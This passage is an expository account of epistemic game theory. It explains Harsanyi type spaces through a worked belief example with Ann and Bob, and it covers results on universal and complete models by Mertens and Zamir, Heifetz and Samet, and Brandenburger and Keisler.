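The usual alternative keeps the strategies unchanged and represents beliefs separately, as types. John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967–68 to model games whose players may not know each other's payoffs. A state in a type space gives each player a strategy and a type, which encodes that player's beliefs.

In the encyclopedia's example for the coordination game, Ann has one type and Bob has two, t₁ and t₂. Ann assigns these probabilities to Bob's type and strategy:

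| Bob's type | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t₁** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **t₂** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If Bob has type t₁, he is certain that Ann plays u. If he has type t₂, he assigns probability 0.2 to u and 0.8 to d.

Ann's first-order belief is about Bob's strategy. Adding up each column shows that she assigns probability 0.9 to l and 0.1 to r. Her expected payoff is 2.7 from u and 0.1 from d, so u is her rational choice.

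Her second-order belief is about Bob's strategy together with his first-order belief:

- With probability 0.5, he plays l and is certain that she plays u.
- With probability 0.4, he plays l and gives u a probability of 0.2.
- With probability 0.1, he plays r and gives u a probability of 0.2.

We can continue to third-order beliefs and beyond, so the type space encodes an infinite hierarchy of beliefs in a few numbers.

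Ann's second-order belief must link Bob's strategy to his belief, because his rationality depends on both. If he has type t₁, only l is rational. If he has type t₂, he expects 0.6 from l and 0.8 from r, so only r is rational. Ann therefore assigns probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to Bob being rational. If we knew only that she assigns probability 0.9 to l and 0.5 to each type, we could conclude only that this probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

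Ann has two possible combinations of strategy and type, and Bob has four, which gives eight states. The encyclopedia turns these states into a partition model in which each player knows their own strategy and type. This model has the same form as a standard knowledge model, with each player's strategy set Sᵢ replaced by Sᵢ × Tᵢ, where Tᵢ is the player's set of types. The encyclopedia then adds the probabilities.

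All eight combinations can occur because beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. In one state, Ann plays d while Bob plays l and has type t₁, so he is wrongly certain that she plays u. The five-state model had to omit the corresponding combination (d, l*) because it treats Bob's information as knowledge.

Types also avoid the problem with l*. We test whether Bob is rational by comparing his strategy with his other strategies while keeping his type fixed, so we never treat his beliefs as something he can choose.

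The players' beliefs in this example cannot come from a common prior. Ann gives t₁ probability one half whichever strategy she plays, but Bob gives d probability 0 if he has type t₁. A common prior would therefore have to give d probability 0, but Bob thinks d is likely when he has type t₂. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* accordingly lists separate priors for Ann and Bob.

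Type spaces and Aumann's partition models can each represent both knowledge and belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. Some writers nevertheless call the use of type spaces "belief-based" and the use of partition models "knowledge-based".

### Is there a model that contains all the others?

A particular type space still leaves out many possible beliefs. In the example, Bob gives u a probability of either 1 or 0.2, and Ann considers no other value. Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg attribute these limits to the game's context, such as its history or the players' conventions, which leads the players to rule out some beliefs.

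To avoid these assumptions, we could look for a universal model, which contains every other model of the same kind. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that one exists for probabilistic type spaces. Partition models of knowledge have no universal model, a result for which the encyclopedia cites Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet (1998).

The difference arises from what happens after infinitely many levels. If each of the events E₁, E₂, E₃, … is contained in the one before, the probabilities Ann gives to the individual events determine the probability she gives to all of them being true, which is the limit of those numbers. But if we know only that she considers each event possible, we can't tell whether she considers it possible that all of them are true. Two partition models can therefore agree on every finite level of knowledge and still differ at the next level, ω₀. They can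 also agree up to ω₀ and differ later, and so on through the ordinals, so every partition model leaves something out.

Transfinite levels added nothing to common knowledge of rationality in infinite games, but they matter here because a universal model must also specify what the players consider possible.

According to the encyclopedia, the negative result depends on the language used to describe knowledge. If we consider only statements of finite length, logicians can build a "canonical" model with one state for every complete and consistent set of such statements, as Lomuscio and colleagues do in one of their proofs. This model represents everything the language can express, but does not separate situations that differ only after infinitely many levels.

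We could also require a model to be complete, like the complete type structures in the work on admissibility. Suppose this means that for every non-empty set of Bob's types, Ann must have a type that considers exactly that set possible, and that the same holds for Bob. A set with more than one member has more non-empty subsets than members, so if either player had more than one type, each would need more types than the other, which is impossible.

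Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed in 2006 that a complete model is impossible even if it only has to cover the sets definable in first-order logic. Their proof builds on a paradox about the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong," where Bob's assumption is his strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. The paradox arises when one asks whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

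Suppose she does. She knows her own beliefs, so she believes that Bob's assumption about her is right, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she does not. Then she believes that his assumption about her is wrong, which again contradicts the supposition.

Completeness is possible for some narrower classes of beliefs. In 2005, Mariotti, Meier and Piccione constructed a model that is complete for the compact subsets of a suitable topological space.
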